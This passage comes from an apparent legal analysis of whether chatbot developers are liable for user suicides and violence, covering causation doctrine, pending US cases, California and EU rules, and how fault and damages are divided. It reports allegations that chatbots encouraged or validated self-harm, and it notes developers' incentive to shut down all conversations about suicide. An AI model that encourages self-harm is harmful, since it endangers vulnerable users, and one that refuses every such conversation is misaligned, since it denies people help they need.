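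A court can find that words alone caused a death, as a Massachusetts criminal case shows. Michelle Carter, then 17, had urged her boyfriend for weeks to end his life. When he stopped an attempt because he was frightened, she told him over the phone to continue. The judge who convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017 relied on that instruction rather than her earlier messages, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. A court taking a similar approach to a chat log would focus on replies to a user who was hesitating, and would tend to miss an early reply that started a spiral, like the first one in the four-step model of distress.

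English law is more favourable to claimants. Thomas Corr, an engineer at a car factory, suffered a severe head injury from a machine in 1996, became depressed and killed himself almost six years later. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), the House of Lords held his employer liable for the death. Corr was legally sane and knew what he was doing, but Lord Bingham reasoned that the depression had impaired Corr's capacity for informed judgment. On this view, a deliberate act may not be free enough to break the chain of causation. Lord Scott would have cut the damages by 20% for Corr's own share of the responsibility, but the majority made no deduction.

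The reasoning in *Corr* seems more accurate about people in crisis than a test that requires an irresistible impulse. But it does not settle a chatbot case, because Corr's employer already owed him a duty to keep him physically safe. A family suing a chatbot developer would first have to persuade a judge that the developer owes users a duty of care about the effect of the chatbot's words.

### What courts have and have not decided

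As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused a death. The rulings so far concern which claims may proceed and where.

The most prominent ruling is the May 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal court in Orlando. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, every claim survived except intentional infliction of emotional distress. The judge also thought Google's alleged involvement supported the theory that it had substantially participated in integrating its models into Character.AI.

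The order does little to establish whether the chatbot caused the boy's death, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the parties settled in January 2026, before the court reached the merits. A commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that early wins like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope about how such litigation will end. The warning is fair, because plaintiffs don't have to produce the hardest evidence until later in a case.

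In the Raine case, Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* lists lack of causation, comparative fault and misuse among OpenAI's defences, along with Section 230, a law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. Futurism quotes OpenAI's claim in the filing that Adam's misuse contributed to the harm "directly and proximately, in whole or in part". OpenAI owes nothing if misuse was the whole cause, but if it was only part of the cause, a jury can only reduce the damages.

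The stronger version will be hard to prove. California's standard instruction on misuse requires the manufacturer to show that the misuse was so extraordinary that it could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI had written rules for conversations about self-harm and ran software to detect them, so it foresaw that users would have them. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said in a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2025) that Adam used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI has a better argument if it can show that Adam deliberately disguised what he wanted, but a developer can expect even that from teenagers.

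The case is now part of a larger group. An order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) coordinated 12 lawsuits in February. OpenAI supported coordination, while Matthew Raine and the bank that represents Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it. By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge there could soon be 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. There were 33 suits on December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

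A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, which requires them to prove a defect and causation but not carelessness. Coordinating the cases could let them use the same experts to establish general causation in each one, but they will still have to prove specific causation separately for each user.

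The comparison also depends on the type of claim. A design defect claim requires a comparison with a safer chatbot, while a failure-to-warn claim requires one with the same chatbot and a better warning, so the family must show that somebody would have read the warning and acted on it. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, told reporters that his son would not have touched ChatGPT if he had known of a risk. This but-for claim is difficult to prove because Mathias had used ChatGPT for schoolwork since 2023, and a general warning might have seemed irrelevant to him. A warning to his parents might have had more effect, since they say they were never worried.

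The federal suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate makes a but-for claim about both deaths, quoted in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the suit because of the state case over Adams's death, but he refused in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling concerned whether a federal court should defer to a state court, but part of the reasoning bears on causation. The state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the federal case whether it contributed to the suicide. Seeborg noted that a developer may have known of one risk and not the other. Two juries could therefore reach different verdicts about the same conversations without contradicting each other.

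In the Florida State University case, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a widow's suit. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports its argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack. That argument concerns duty and foreseeability, so OpenAI could win without anyone deciding whether ChatGPT's answers made a difference. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow has also had to argue that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. Whether the attack was foreseeable probably depends on how openly the gunman discussed it. A question about when a building is busy reveals very little by itself, but a good deal if it follows long conversations about mass shootings.

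*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) expects negligence and wrongful death claims of this kind to depend on causation and the facts of each case. The closest completed trials are about social media. In March 2026, verdicts in New Mexico and California courts held social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Jurors are evidently willing to find that a product harmed someone by affecting their mind. But a chat log gives both sides much more specific evidence than a record of hours spent scrolling, so chatbot cases may be easier for plaintiffs to win when the log reflects badly on the chatbot and harder when it does not.

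### Rules that change what claimants must prove

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company therefore effectively cannot present its own chatbot as a superseding cause. This is sensible, because participants in experiments rated an AI as more of a cause when it had chosen the harmful act itself. But companies can still present other evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so OpenAI can still argue that Adam would have died anyway. In the three-variable model, AB 316 limits what a developer can argue about where the reply came from, but not what it can argue about the equation for the harm.

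Another California law, SB 243, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Someone who suffered a lesser injury from the missing protocol can therefore recover damages without proving that it caused a death.

The European Union has gone further. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, so it will not help the families in any of the cases described here. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and it covers medically recognized damage to psychological health. Claimants start with the burden of proving a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

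- Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect, the court must presume the causal link.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what it presumes is likely.

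The company can rebut each presumption. How much the second one helps families will depend on how judges understand "typically". Seizures typically follow from stopping epilepsy medication, so a court might well presume a link between bad dosing advice and a seizure. Suicide is not a typical result of talking to even a badly designed chatbot, since almost all users survive. A judge could instead ask whether suicide is typical of the harms that result from validating suicidal thoughts, and the answer would be yes. The directive does not specify which question judges should ask.

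Developers may also argue that bad advice is information, not a defect. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that dangerous, inaccurate advice on treating pain with horseradish did not make the newspaper that printed it a defective product. The directive's introductory text also excludes the content of digital files such as e-books. But a chatbot differs from a newspaper because its developer designs the software that writes the advice, and a complaint about missing safeguards is a complaint about that software.

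Britain has no equivalent reform. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that explains how English law applies to new technology, consulted in 2026 on a draft statement about harms from AI. The draft starts from the view that courts can apply ordinary private law to the people and companies behind an AI system, since the system itself cannot be liable. *Corr* and the usual tests of causation would therefore apply to an English chatbot case.

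### Dividing the damages

When several parties were at fault, jurors in most American states assign each a percentage of the blame. The percentages must add up to 100, so the developer's share, like a Shapley value, usually shrinks if jurors find another party at fault. This gives the developer a reason to blame doctors, relatives, the police or another chatbot. In California, jurors can even assign a share to someone who hasn't been sued.

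The amount a defendant owes for a given percentage of responsibility depends on the jurisdiction. Suppose a user dies after a chatbot and an acquaintance both encouraged a harmful act. The family's losses are $2 million in lost income and expenses and $8 million for the loss of the user's companionship. The next table shows what the developer might have to pay under two possible verdicts.

| Fault of user, developer and acquaintance | California | Florida | EU directive |
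|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 50%, 30% | $5.6 million | $5 million | $8 million |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | $3.2 million | $0 | $4 million |

In California, the family can collect from the developer all of its financial losses minus the user's share, but only the developer's share of its other losses. On the first verdict, that is 80% of $2 million plus 50% of $8 million, or $5.6 million. In Florida, the developer pays only its share of all losses, and a person who was more than 50% at fault for their own harm normally recovers nothing. The EU directive lets a court reduce the damages for the injured person's fault but not for anyone else's. The figures in the last column apply if the court deducts exactly the user's share and national law compensates the whole $10 million.

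Under Florida's cut-off, a family recovers half of its losses if jurors put a suicidal user's share of the fault at 50%, and nothing if they put it at 51%. Nguyen and colleagues found that people who cannot assign fault to an AI sometimes shift it to the user or victim, so even a small shift of this kind could decide a case.

Fault is divided differently when the user attacked somebody else, because the victim usually has none. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a California jury assigned 75% of the fault to a man's attacker, 20% to the bar where it happened and 5% to the victim, and the bar had to pay only 20% of the damages for pain and suffering. Florida's Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), refusing to let a store reduce what it owed for poor security by sharing the fault with a gunman. If a court applied this reasoning to the Florida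 State University shooting and found OpenAI negligent, the company could not reduce what it owed because the gunman was much more at fault.

The Florida rule seems right where the duty existed specifically to protect people from an attacker. Without the rule, a careless company would pay less the worse the attacker behaved. The rule is harsher on a company that contributed one minor detail to an attack that somebody else planned in full, because the company could owe nearly all the damages.

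### Should claimants have less to prove?

The best argument for easing the burden of proof is that developers hold most of the evidence, including the logs and everything needed to rerun a conversation.

Courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof for similar reasons. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign. Nobody saw them drown, so their family could not prove that a lifeguard would have saved them. The California Supreme Court made the hotel prove that a lifeguard would not have saved them, because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A developer that skips human review of flagged conversations deprives a family of evidence in much the same way, since a reviewer would have recorded how serious the user's condition looked.

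But a court can often order a company to hand over a missing log. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI until April 17 to produce a man's chat logs for the lawyers of a woman who said he was threatening her, a little over a week after she sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A presumption is therefore needed only when the company has lost or withheld the evidence.

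A presumption that developers can seldom rebut would also make them pay for harm they did not cause. In the earlier example, three of every 100,000 users come to harm, and one of them would not have been harmed without the chatbot. If nobody can tell which one, the probability of necessity is 1/3 in each case. All three families would lose under the ordinary rule, so the developer would pay nothing for the harm it caused. A strong presumption would let all three win, and the developer would pay three times as much as it should. If it instead paid each family a third of the damages, the total would be right, but one family would receive far too little and the other two would be paid for harm the chatbot did not cause.

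Overpayment would strengthen companies' existing motive to end every conversation about suicide. In the hypothetical group of 100 users in crisis, that policy harmed five people instead of four. Chatbots would probably also stop giving frank advice about medication, including advice that sends people back to their doctors.

A better solution would treat the two links in the causal chain differently. The developer is in the best position to show whether a missing safeguard would have changed the reply, so it should have to prove that the safeguard would have made no difference, at least if it has not kept what is needed to rerun the conversation. The claimant should still have to prove that a different reply would have changed what the user did, because relatives and doctors usually know more about that than the developer does. The AI Liability Directive that the European Commission proposed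 in 2022 made roughly this distinction. It included a presumption that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's output, but no presumption that the output had led to the damage. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025.

This would still leave some families without compensation for deaths that a chatbot caused, because nobody can prove what a particular person would have done without it. Lost-chance damages would help these families, and awarding them seems a more honest response to that uncertainty than presuming causation from a one-in-three chance.

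### When the company cannot pay

A family can prove its case and still collect very little if the company is bankrupt. Character.AI, which had faced suits over the deaths of several young users, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In early December it said that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running.

Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, and people with unproven injury claims have to wait alongside its other unsecured creditors. If $20 million is left to cover $200 million of unsecured claims, each creditor gets ten cents on the dollar, and a family with a $5.6 million claim receives $560,000. The buyer in a bankruptcy sale usually takes the business free of most earlier claims. The chatbot can therefore keep operating under a new owner while liability for past harm stays with the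 old company, which has almost no money.

Insurance may cover part of the loss, and other defendants remain. The allegation about Google's part in Character.AI's models is therefore much more important than it looked in 2025, at least for families who have not settled. Under California's rules, if one company at fault is bankrupt, a second company also at fault can be required to pay all of a family's recoverable financial losses, but not the bankrupt company's share of the damages for losing a child.
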